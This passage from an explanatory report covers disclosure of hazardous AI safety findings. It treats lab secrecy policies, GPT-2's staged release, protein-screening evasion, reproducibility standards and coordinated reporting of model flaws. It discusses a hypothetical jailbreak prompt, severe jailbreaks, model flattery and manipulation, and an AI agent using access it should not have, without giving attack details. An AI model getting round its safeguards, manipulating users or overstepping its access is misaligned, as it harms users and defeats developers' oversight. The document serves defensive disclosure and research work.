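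Researchers reported that the policy also helped them think more freely at closed retreats, because they knew nothing would get out without a further decision. They no longer had to assess each idea for danger before mentioning it to a colleague. MIRI acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to work with outsiders on the same problems, and considered this a real drawback.

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought the policy useful if only because it would produce data about its consequences. Outsiders haven't learned much from it so far. In December 2020, MIRI's Nate Soares wrote that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. It is hard to say whether secrecy contributed to this without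 seeing the unpublished work.

MIRI began scaling back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. Its 2024 strategy update prioritized policy and public communication over research, and neither renewed nor withdrew the 2018 default. If the default still applies, it now covers far less research.

The AI safety company Conjecture published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* in July 2022. The policy covers only information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). Staff label every project secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, while named groups may know about a private one.

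Under Conjecture's policy, anyone can ask to start a project as secret, and the company's "infohazard coordinator" has to accept unless there is a good reason to refuse. The coordinator was Connor Leahy, who had earlier decided not to release his copy of GPT-2. Moving a project from secret to private is harder, because everyone on the project and the coordinator must agree. To make it public, everyone on the project must agree again, along with a strong majority of trusted outsiders, whom Conjecture was still recruiting when it published the policy.

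This gives every member of a project a veto. If each of six members has a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a safe release, there is a 26% chance that at least one of them will, even before the outsiders review it.

Conjecture had a reason to limit how many people knew a secret. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping it, the chance that they all do is only 21%. With three reviewers who are each 95% reliable, there is a 14% chance that at least one leaks the finding, so a bigger panel may improve the judgement but also makes a leak more likely.

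It also explains why Conjecture's approach conflicts with ECAISA's public log. Ideally, Conjecture wanted only people who needed to know to find out how many secret projects existed, though staff were supposed to admit that they followed a policy of hiding some things if someone asked them directly.

An undated version of Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* on the company's website lists the coordinator's successors by job title instead of by name. This version doesn't show whether the company still follows the policy.

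Anthropic's staff have said that the company decides case by case what to publish and treats no area of research as automatically safe. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and sends difficult cases to a formal information hazard review. Their description doesn't cover who sits on that review or how they decide. Wasil and colleagues also cite a 2023 post in which Anthropic said it rarely published capabilities research, to avoid speeding up AI progress. It is unclear how much of this still holds in 2026.

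In its charter, already in force when Axios covered MIRI's announcement in 2018, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". The prediction doesn't cover who decides what to publish, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have made its current rules for approving papers public.

Wasil and colleagues recommend that laboratories set up review boards drawn from their safety and security teams, and that researchers fill in a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing. Reviewers would then also see work that looks safe, which ECAISA's committee does not. But everyone on such a board would work for the laboratory.

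### When a review protects the reviewer

A company that can block dangerous papers can also block embarrassing ones. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, had tightened its publication rules. According to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of that report, DeepMind now delayed certain papers by six months and required researchers to get several approvals. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the Financial Times relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists.

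Some of them said that DeepMind not only delayed research but also held back work showing that Google's own models performed worse, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Sherwood News reports these claims in *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, which covers the same report.

A review that judged only hazard would probably treat these cases differently. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a Google model scores lower than a competitor's, so there is no safety reason to hide it. A paper on flaws in OpenAI's models might well help attackers, and it could be right to delay it while OpenAI worked on a fix. The accounts don't establish how DeepMind's managers reasoned in either case. They describe the rules as staff saw them in early 2025, and DeepMind may have changed the rules since.

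Companies may also want a say in what outsiders publish about them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon backed "editorial independence". But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish in talks about "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the companies. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still seeking this control on 5 October. The companies worried that embedded evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

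Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods and conclusions and decide what to publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides establish a working relationship. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether there were major redactions.

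Neither reply rules out the problem. The firms that need approval are those doing their first evaluation for Anthropic, and they are probably in the weakest position to resist a change. Redaction can also hide the most important information, even when nobody intends it to. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what laboratories consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk.

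It helps to keep the question of danger separate from other objections. Conjecture's policy explicitly excludes risks to the company's reputation. Under ECAISA, reviewers have to write down who could misuse the material and how. An employee can informally ask a reviewer which passage would help which attackers, what it would let them do, and when the restriction would end. A reviewer who can't answer probably has some other objection. The company may have a legitimate trade secret to protect, but then it should say so and not call the restriction a safety measure.

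Written reasons are less useful if only the reviewer's managers read them. At least one person with no stake in the company's reputation should be able to overrule the reviewer or tell outsiders that a restriction exists.

### Authors without an organisation

An independent researcher has no committee or coordinator, but can ask three people privately and commit beforehand to publishing only if at least two are in favor. With the numbers used earlier, this cuts the author's chance of wrongly publishing from 5% to 0.7%, provided the reviewers don't share blind spots.

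For a dangerous prompt, one reviewer might know network security, another might know how developers train and protect language models, and the third might study misuse more generally. They should preferably have different employers. It is best to ask each reviewer before they hear what the others think, because people's opinions tend to converge when they discuss a question first.

Suitable reviewers include academics who have published on the particular threat, staff at safety research institutes, and specialists at funders that regularly deal with these questions. Authors often hesitate to contact well-known experts, but biosecurity specialists, who have had this problem for longer, say they would much rather hear a mistaken worry than see a dangerous finding spread because its author was too nervous to ask. Experts who are too busy can often pass the question to a more junior colleague.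 Some alignment researchers have suggested a public list of people willing to advise in confidence, which would help authors who don't know anyone in the field.

The first message should contain very little. Its recipient may forward it, an assistant may read it, and a copy will probably sit in an archive for years. It only needs enough for the expert to decide whether to talk and how to do so safely. For example:

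> I think I have found a weakness in a widely used language model that could help people attack computer networks. I have not published it, and as far as I know nobody else has. Could you advise me on whether to publish, or suggest someone who could? I would rather not put details in writing. Is there a secure way for us to talk?

The message leaves out the prompt, the success rate, the code and the name of the model. If the expert agrees to keep the conversation confidential, the author can describe the general effect and reveal more only if the advice depends on it. An expert can often say whether a fix is likely to exist, and who could make it, without seeing the exact prompt. The author doesn't need to build a stronger attack to be taken seriously.

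If a reviewer doesn't reply, the author shouldn't treat that as approval. The author should set a date for trying someone else, but shouldn't send the message to dozens of people, since each one might pass it on. Waiting is easier if the author won't lose credit for the discovery. Wasil and colleagues suggest that laboratories keep withheld findings in private, time-stamped repositories, and an independent author can do much the same with a dated private copy.

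If the reviewers disagree, the author should find out why before counting votes. One of them may know about a similar attack or an existing protection that the others haven't heard of. The author can share that information with the other two, without saying who supplied it, and ask whether it changes their answers.

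## Choosing how much to release and how others can check it

Reviewers who agree that a finding is too dangerous to publish in full still have to decide how much of it to release. The researcher with the dangerous prompt could reveal that the flaw exists, how often the prompt works, how to search for similar prompts, or the prompt itself. The researcher could also share different parts with different people.

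ECAISA, Keivan Navaie's proposed code, lets its review committee choose among four levels of release. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie compares this system to how drug companies publish a drug's trial protocol, statistical plan and data on harmful effects, but not its recipe. Outsiders can judge that evidence without learning how to make the drug.

### Four levels of release

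At the public level, authors release their code, their overall results, the software that runs and scores the tests, and as much data as the law allows. They also summarise what they are still unsure about. Anyone can rerun the work and catch the authors' mistakes. But public release doesn't protect against misuse, and authors who underestimated the danger can't take back what they released.

Authors can instead publish with redactions, removing the prompts, attack details or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that would help someone do harm, and recording their reasons. A redacted paper might give the dangerous prompt's success rate and general type but not its wording. Readers then can't check the main result. Other companies can't test their own models for the flaw unless they get the prompt some other way.

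Redaction fails when a reader can rebuild the missing part from the rest. Suppose a paper leaves out the prompt but includes the program that found it, the scoring rule and the name of the model. Anyone who can use the model can run the search again. Replacing the program with a detailed description stops only people who can't write the program themselves, and perhaps not for long. As Shevlane and Dafoe point out, a publication without code often leads to further work that makes the method easier to apply.

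An author can test a redaction by asking a skilled, trusted colleague who hasn't seen the original to recover what was removed from the draft. If the colleague succeeds in two days, the redaction would probably delay attackers of similar skill by about two days. The colleague should also get the appendices, the code repository with its earlier versions, and the slides from any talks, because any of these may contain what the paper leaves out.

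Under controlled access, authors share the sensitive files on agreed terms with vetted outsiders, such as people who want to replicate the result. Defenders get the details, and other readers get some independent confirmation. But somebody has to check applicants, store the files safely and answer requests, possibly for years.

Whoever controls access to a model can abuse that power. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that auditors may appear to risk losing early access if they share unflattering results. It proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets access.

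Controlled access fails completely if the files leak. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service and planned to release the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened.

In a delayed release, authors announce that the material exists, explain why they are holding it back, and release it once the risk has fallen or protections are in place. For a flaw report, the wait often depends on how long the developer needs for a fix. The delay protects users, but until the release everyone has to rely on a result that nobody has checked. The protection fails if someone else finds the flaw first, perhaps with help from the announcement.

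Delay can also become permanent secrecy without anyone deciding that it should. The author may change jobs, the company may lose interest, and the files may be forgotten. If a flaw can't be fixed, a condition like "once protections exist" may never be met, so it is safer to also set a date for reviewing the decision.

Authors can combine these levels. The researcher could publish the success rate and the test method now, give the prompt to the developer and two outside testers, and publish the prompt a year after the fix. To get full marks for transparency under ECAISA, authors who withhold something must give their reasons, set a review date, and explain how qualified people can access it. "Available on request" earns no credit unless the authors explain how to make a request.

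### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI combined delay with controlled access when it released GPT-2. It built the model in four sizes, and in February 2019 it published the smallest and withheld the rest. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, OpenAI announced in May that it would release the model in stages.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What came with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper and a blog post |
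| May | 355 million | Samples of text from larger models, and a basic detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release so far, and a standard legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Code and a stronger detector |

(Crootof, writing in October 2019, gives the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, apparently for the same models.)

OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), describes the gaps between release stages as time for analysing risks and benefits. OpenAI watched how people used the model sizes it had already released and talked to other researchers and policymakers. It also gave four research organisations access to the full model before releasing it to the public. Cornell University studied whether the model's text could fool people, and the University of Oregon looked for bias. The University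 of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still worked after the model was retrained on specialised text. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model.

In August OpenAI planned to release the largest model within a few months, but said a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change the plan.

The partners did find reasons for concern. In one group that Cornell surveyed, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the GPT-2 samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign might. The Middlebury researchers showed that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

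By November, though, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing this and no cases of it. It acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat.

Cornell also asked people to rate the text's credibility out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI said that the small final increase made it more inclined to release the largest model. That is reasonable for the last step alone, but the larger increase had come with the 774-million model, which OpenAI released in August. If a developer compares each stage only with the one before, it can justify a series of small steps that add up to a release it would have refused at the start. It would be safer to decide in advance what total level of risk would stop the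 release.

OpenAI's best detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used on its own. In August, it had estimated that a practical detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

For example, suppose a website gets a million posts a day and machines write 1% of them. A detector that is right 95% of the time would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts, but it would also wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only 990. Releasing the detector also helped anyone who wanted to evade it.

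Critics gave opposing reasons for rejecting the plan. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first said that models like GPT-2 weren't dangerous. When he later defended his own team's decision to publish a model in full, he accepted that such models carried dangers but argued that this made openness more important, because researchers needed the tools to study misuse. The two master's students who replicated GPT-2 published their version to show that an attacker could easily replicate it too, which they thought made partial release pointless.

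They had a point about replication. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters. But as far as OpenAI knew, nobody had yet publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size, and several groups had adopted similar restrictions. OpenAI found it hard to coordinate with these groups because doing so meant talking openly about unreleased work, and it was often unclear whom to contact.

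It is hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm. The lack of known misuse could mean that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, that the delay worked, or that nobody noticed the misuse. The clearest benefit was that the partners could study the full model before everyone had it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that there is no standard length for a staged release, and that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

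### AI-designed proteins and DNA screening

Unlike GPT-2, a later case in biology had a single group of defenders who could install a fix. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch requests for the genetic instructions for dangerous proteins. In a project led from Microsoft, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues found that freely available AI tools could redesign such proteins so that the software often failed to recognise them. They did this work on computers and didn't make the proteins.

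The researchers began the project in 2023 and shared the problem in confidence with DNA companies, makers of screening software and biosecurity experts. Together they developed and installed improvements to the software. *Science* published the peer-reviewed paper in October 2025, after these fixes were in use.

The team tested four screening tools on tens of thousands of redesigned versions of 72 proteins. Before the fixes, the tools couldn't catch the redesigned versions reliably. Afterwards they caught, on average, about 97% of the versions that the team considered most likely to still work. That figure depends on computer predictions of which versions would work, and it comes from test sequences, not real customers' orders.

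The paper leaves out the sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, controls access to them. Applicants have to say who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. Experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material.

This arrangement combined delay, redaction and controlled access. It also addresses one weakness of ordinary controlled access, because neither Microsoft nor the authors can simply turn away a researcher who might embarrass them. But it depends on a nonprofit continuing to store the files and review requests long after the authors have moved on to other work.

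A similar approach would not have worked for GPT-2, because no update could stop readers from believing fake text. It could work for the dangerous prompt, as long as everyone uses the model through the company's servers.

### Trusting a claim without seeing the evidence

Most readers of the protein paper can see the detection rates but not the sequences behind them. How much this matters depends on the kind of claim. A researcher can show that a flaw exists by demonstrating it, and a trusted outsider can check the demonstration quickly. Showing that a system is safe requires evidence that failures don't occur, and the strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly the researcher looked for them.

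Suppose the researcher says the dangerous prompt nearly always works. An outside tester runs it 20 times, and it works every time. If the true success rate were only 80%, 20 successes in a row would happen about 1% of the time, so an hour of controlled access is enough to support the claim well.

Suppose a company says its model never helps with attacks, and a tester gets 300 harmless answers in a row. At 95% confidence, this rules out failure rates above about 1%, but only for requests like the ones tested. Without seeing the requests, a reader can't tell whether the tester tried hard enough to make the model fail.

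Outside checks seem to be rare even when nothing is secret. In a pilot study, Navaie found that none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to break its main result. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Navaie also classified the papers alone.

ECAISA includes some less demanding measures that make withheld evidence easier to trust. Authors should disclose any access to a model that outsiders wouldn't have. When they report attempts to break a system, they should publish a description of the attacker they assumed, the limits the testers worked under and what counted as success, even if they keep the attacks private.

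Navaie also wants authors to publish a digital fingerprint, called a hash, of each important file they release, so that anyone can tell if the file later changes. An author could publish one for a withheld file too. The hash doesn't reveal the contents, but when the file comes out, readers can check that it matches. If the file is a short prompt, the author should add a long random string to it before hashing, because otherwise an attacker could guess the prompt and check the guess against the hash. A match shows only that the author had the file when they published the hash and hasn't changed it since, so somebody still has to check whether the prompt works.

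### A proposal for NeurIPS

Conferences could require some of these checks. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the hardest to reproduce. Image recognition papers usually include code and a fixed set of test images, but a company may publish only a summary to support its claim that its newest model poses little risk.

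One proposal is for NeurIPS to require a claim inventory from papers on the most capable general-purpose models. Authors would list every safety claim, its scope and the evidence needed to check it. They would also state which version of the model they tested, in what setting and with which safeguards on, and what remains uncertain.

The rule would apply when authors use a result to argue that a model is safe enough, that it has or hasn't crossed a danger threshold, or that its safeguards are adequate. It wouldn't apply to a plain benchmark score. But it would cover any paper that reports tests for certain dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks autonomously, whatever the paper concludes.

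For each claim, the authors would choose one of three tiers, and reviewers could challenge their choice.

| Tier | When it applies | What authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release adds no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules, model version and instructions for rerunning the test | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | Release is risky, but confidential review is possible | Private access for reviewers, plus a public summary and reasons for each redaction | Strong conclusions with stated qualifications |
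| Restricted | Even confidential review isn't possible | A public statement of the claim and why nobody outside can check it | Background only |

A panel of five to seven people would review the controlled material. Members would be academics with no recent funding from a leading AI company, staff of government AI safety institutes, or researchers from established evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anyone who had written a paper with one of the authors in the past five years would have to step aside. A single expert could review less hazardous material, such as a large but harmless set of private test questions.

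The files would stay on the secure systems of an outside institution that knows the subject, and the panel couldn't make copies. The panel would then write a public statement of 200 to 500 words for the published paper, saying whether the evidence supports the claim.

Vishwarupe and colleagues give an invented example in which authors claim that a model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 secret prompts. The panel finds the claim adequately supported but notes several gaps, including one that readers could not have found from the paper alone. The AI system that graded the answers disagreed with most of the human graders on about 8% of a sample of 200. At that rate, about 190 of the 2,400 grades would be doubtful.

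Authors could keep a restricted claim in a paper, but they couldn't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold, that its safeguards are adequate or that the company was right to release the model. If the main empirical result depended on such a claim, the paper wouldn't be suitable for the conference as an empirical safety paper. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this "right-scaling" the claim.

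The rule would apply to warnings as well as reassurances, so an author couldn't base a paper on secret evidence that a model has crossed a danger threshold. The rule seems right for reassurances, because a company shouldn't get scientific credit for saying "trust us". It is less clearly right for warnings, because ignoring a true warning may do far more harm than investigating a false one. An author with secret evidence of danger would have to find someone who can review it confidentially, or take the warning somewhere other than a conference.

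Controlled review would also limit anonymity. The institution storing the files would know who the authors were, but would remove their names before the panel saw anything. Even so, the files may include details of a particular version of a model, and if the model were unreleased, the panel could infer from those details which company the authors probably worked for.

One objection is that companies could skip NeurIPS and publish on their own websites. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies still submit important work to the conference because peer review gives it credibility, and that the rule would cover only the claims for which they want that credibility. That is a fair answer, but the rule would still miss many of the most important claims, since companies often make them in their own reports when they release a model.

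Another objection is that the panel could leak material or become too close to the companies it reviews. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that the pool of qualified reviewers is small and overlaps with those companies. They propose fixed three-year terms and access logs that auditors can inspect. These measures should help, but they can't enlarge the pool.

They would start with the inventory in the first year, try the panel on at most five papers in the second, and label accepted papers by tier in the third. Five papers would need 200 to 300 hours of panel time, or 40 to 60 hours each.

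### The STREAM reporting standard

Vishwarupe and colleagues designed their inventory to fit STREAM, a standard for companies' published reports on their own models. McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM in 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemistry and biology, and comes with a three-page template for developers to fill in.

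STREAM asks developers to explain:

- what threat a test is meant to measure, and what result would be worrying
- how they built and graded the test
- which model they tested, and how hard they tried to bring out its full ability
- how the model performed, and how uncertain the result is
- how people or other systems performed on the same test
- how they got from the results to their conclusion about risk

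Developers can make a test score easier to interpret, without publishing any of the questions, by also reporting how people scored and how often the model refused to answer. A score of 62% on a test of laboratory knowledge could be alarming if experts average 50%, or unremarkable if students average 80%. It also means little if the model refused a third of the questions, because someone might find a way around the refusals.

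Companies often leave out details needed to make sense of their results. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, company summaries of outside attempts to draw out dangerous abilities almost never include the test procedure or the reasons for the danger threshold.

STREAM makes gaps easier to spot, but a developer could fill in every part of the template and still run a weak test or report it inaccurately. Navaie notes that work done under ECAISA would meet many of STREAM's requirements, but that STREAM doesn't require independent attempts to break a result or a detailed plan published before the tests. STREAM works best alongside a reviewer who can see the withheld material.

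### Outside review of Claude Mythos Preview

Such review had advanced by April 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the company's safety policy from that month commits it to publishing risk reports with as few redactions as possible, while outside reviewers receive a private version. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment for the model. The British government's AI Security Institute and a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute published their own evaluations, so the public didn't have to rely only on Anthropic's account.

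Vishwarupe and colleagues regard Anthropic's risk report as the most cooperative kind of disclosure currently available, but still find it inadequate. Anthropic redacted key sections and relied heavily on internal methods to test what the model could do. Other researchers couldn't reproduce the results that mattered most for safety.

A reviewer who reads the private version can tell the public whether the redactions hide something important, but reading it isn't enough to judge whether the company's tests were any good. That requires access to the model, the test questions and the grading. Reviewers also need the right to publish what they find, which AI companies have been reluctant to give some evaluators without conditions.

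Reviewers can help readers by stating the terms of their access. A short statement could be enough:

> We read the complete report and reran two of its five tests. The public version leaves out the test questions and the results of one test. Those results are less reassuring than the public summary suggests. The company chose us and paid for our time. It could ask us to remove confidential details but couldn't change our conclusions. It asked for one change, which we made.

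If a reviewer can't publish a statement like this, readers should give the review less weight. They should also be careful with a statement in which the reviewer lists what they saw but doesn't say whether the redactions affect the conclusion.

### Can small groups afford this?

A large company can spare people to prepare files, answer reviewers' questions and run a committee, but two graduate students probably can't. If conferences require all of this, they may strengthen the companies that already have the most staff, computing power and access to models. Navaie accepts this objection and warns that without support, the rules could shut out researchers with fewer resources.

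Part of the reply is that the requirements depend on the claim. Under ECAISA, authors doing early, exploratory work only need to label speculation, record what they are unsure about and disclose conflicts of interest. ECAISA requires independent checks for claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures, and for claims that justify releasing a system. Under the NeurIPS proposal, which works similarly, most authors would spend a few minutes confirming that the rules don't apply to them, while those with relevant claims might spend several hours on the inventory. The institutions that store the files would pay for secure review. If they couldn't, the conference's foundation would pay the reviewers.

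The rest of Navaie's reply depends on outside funding. He suggests that funders set aside 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for independent attempts to refute important claims. He also wants free computing time for replications, shared testing software, and help from conferences in preparing files for release.

In a hypothetical example, a funder that spends $10 million a year on safety research and sets aside 5% for reviews would have $500,000, enough for 100 reviews if each takes 50 hours at $100 an hour. But those reviews would take 5,000 hours, or about three people working full time for a year. Very few people have the right expertise and no ties to the companies, so money alone may not solve the problem, at least at first.

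Until such support exists, small groups can ask for a smaller review. The researcher with the dangerous prompt needs only one qualified outsider to confirm that it works, preferably someone who has already advised on whether to publish. That person could run the 20 trials in an afternoon and sign a statement of what happened. Checking a claim that a model is safe will take longer, and a small group that can't get a proper review should make a narrower claim.

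## Telling the affected developers before the public

After deciding what to publish, an author may still need to wait while someone fixes the flaw. In software security, coordinated disclosure begins when the finder of a flaw reports it privately to the vendor, the company or project responsible for the software. The vendor acknowledges the report, checks it and works on a fix. The details become public on a date agreed with the vendor or set by the finder, often whether or not the fix is ready.

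A finder who can't reach the vendor can ask a coordinator for help. One of the oldest is CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, which describes its steps in *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. Its staff try to verify the report and decide whether to take the case. If they take it, they contact the vendor and start planning for publication.

### What a deadline is for

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes the details of a flaw 45 days after the initial report, even if no patch exists. Elsewhere, CERT/CC counts the 45 days from its first attempt to contact the vendor. The date can move if attackers are already using the flaw, if the threat is unusually serious or trivial, or if the fix means changing an established standard. Vendors can also negotiate the date.

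Google's bug-hunting team, Project Zero, gives vendors twice as long, 90 days, to fix a bug. If the vendor does so in time, the team waits another 30 days after the fix before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. Willis (2025) calls this rule "90+30". For example, if the team reports a bug on 1 March and the vendor fixes it on 20 April, the team publishes the details on 20 May. If the vendor doesn't fix it in time, the team publishes them on 30 May.

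In July 2025 the team also began a trial of early notices. About a week after reporting a bug, it publishes the names of the vendor and product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires.

Without a deadline, a vendor can keep postponing the fix with few consequences for itself. Its users can't protect themselves from a flaw they haven't heard of, and attackers may find it in the meantime. CERT/CC describes its policy as a balance between the public's need to know and the vendor's need for time. There is some evidence that the pressure of disclosure works. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2010 which found that disclosure greatly sped up companies' release of patches. But the pressure depends on the vendor believing that the author will publish, so an author shouldn't announce a date without being willing to keep it.

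### Where AI flaws differ

A programmer can usually tell whether a software bug is still there, but a flaw in a language model is harder to check because the model may answer the same prompt differently each time. The flaw can become rarer without disappearing. Suppose a prompt triggers the flaw 5% of the time and the developer says it has fixed the problem. If the author tries the prompt 20 times without triggering the flaw, that is weak evidence of a fix, because the chance of that result without a fix is 36%. It would take 59 such attempts in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

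The model may also change during the argument. Longpre and colleagues point out that users of a hosted service often can't see which version they are using and may not be able to reproduce a flaw after the company changes the service. An author should therefore save dated records of every test before sending the report.

Some flaws have no complete fix. When an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) finds and uses access it shouldn't have, there is no patch to issue and no vulnerability number to publish, according to Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

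A deadline for fixing a flaw makes little sense if nobody knows how to fix it. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, therefore treats two kinds of flaw differently in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of August 2026. It generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first, then publishes within 60 days. To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be clearly undesirable, give malicious people real help in the near term, and have a specific fix that the developer could feasibly make. A few severe jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) qualify, particularly those that work for almost any request.

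For behavioural flaws, such as flattery, manipulation or bad advice on mental health, Transluce decides case by case whether to notify the developer before publishing. It asks whether the developer could and would fix the flaw in that time, and whether secrecy would protect anyone. If attackers would gain little, publishing at once may help people choose a safer product. This approach seems right, since the usual argument for waiting is that a fix is coming. The dangerous prompt would probably count as a security vulnerability if the company can block it.

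AI flaws also tend to affect more than one company's models. A prompt that works on one developer's model may work on several others, so a company that fixes its own model and announces the flaw could expose other companies' users. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, so the person who finds a flaw has to tell each affected developer.

### The 2025 proposal

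In 2025 Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed adapting the habits of software security to general-purpose AI. The 34 authors came from 24 organisations, including Google and Microsoft. Their first recommendation is a standard flaw report. According to a summary by Longpre and Appel, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, it would give:

- the system, and the time when the tester saw the flaw
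- what happens, and how to reproduce it
- which policies the behaviour violates
- tags that help the developer decide what to fix first
- for harmful or wrong outputs, how often they appear in response to relevant prompts

Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) describes rules of good faith that testers would follow, including doing no harm to users, safeguarding privacy and reporting responsibly.

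In return, developers would offer safe harbour. Their terms of service may forbid things that testers need to do, such as reverse engineering or collecting data automatically. Under the proposal, a developer would promise not to take legal action unless there was evidence that the tester had broken the rules, and would also protect testers from punitive account bans. Such bans matter a great deal when testers can only study a model through an account with its developer.

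Without the requirement for evidence, a developer could decide by itself who acted in good faith and withdraw the protection from anyone whose finding embarrassed it.

The most ambitious recommendation is a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would pass each report to everyone who might need to act, including model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, it would set a suitable delay before publication and help settle requests for more time. This would save the finder a lot of work, but a central store of unfixed flaws would also be an attractive target for attackers, as Longpre and colleagues later acknowledged in *FLARE-AI*.

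### What has been adopted since

The reporting form now exists as FLARE-AI, an open-source tool with six required fields, or up to 30 in a longer version. Testers can download a finished report without identifying themselves, or have the tool send it to several AI developers, databases and coordinators at once. Several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to it. Its creators haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

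The tool doesn't set publication dates or negotiate with developers, and no centre that would do this for AI flaws appears to have opened. In August 2026 a group of more than 120 technology organisations proposed SAFE, an exchange for confidential reports of AI security incidents, but it is still a draft. The American government's new "Gold Eagle" clearinghouse instead handles weaknesses that AI systems find in ordinary software, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

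In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes for other firms, published standard safe-harbour terms for AI research. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026), firms that adopt the terms agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it. They also grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service and support the researcher if somebody else brings a claim. The terms cover only systems that the firm owns or controls, so a researcher testing a prompt on three companies' models needs all three to adopt them.

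The law gives security researchers little protection. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), from the research-policy group Disclose.io, found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of ten American state bills on advanced AI. The same group's newsletter, *Policy Pulse* (2026), reports that the US Copyright Office refused an exemption for AI security research in 2024, though supporters could apply again in 2026. A draft British legal defence for security researchers would cover roughly 300 of 69,600 professionals.

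*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied 264 companies that build AI products and found that 36% had no way to report a vulnerability and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Of the policies that did address AI flaws, 90% accepted reports of someone copying a model, 45% accepted reports of harmful output, and 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks.

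### How three developers take reports

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports, but none has an open bounty that clearly covers the dangerous prompt.

Anthropic pays for reports of flaws in its infrastructure and code. In its bounty rules of May 2026, it excludes jailbreaks and harmful output and asks people to email reports of these to a separate address. It doesn't promise to pay for those reports.

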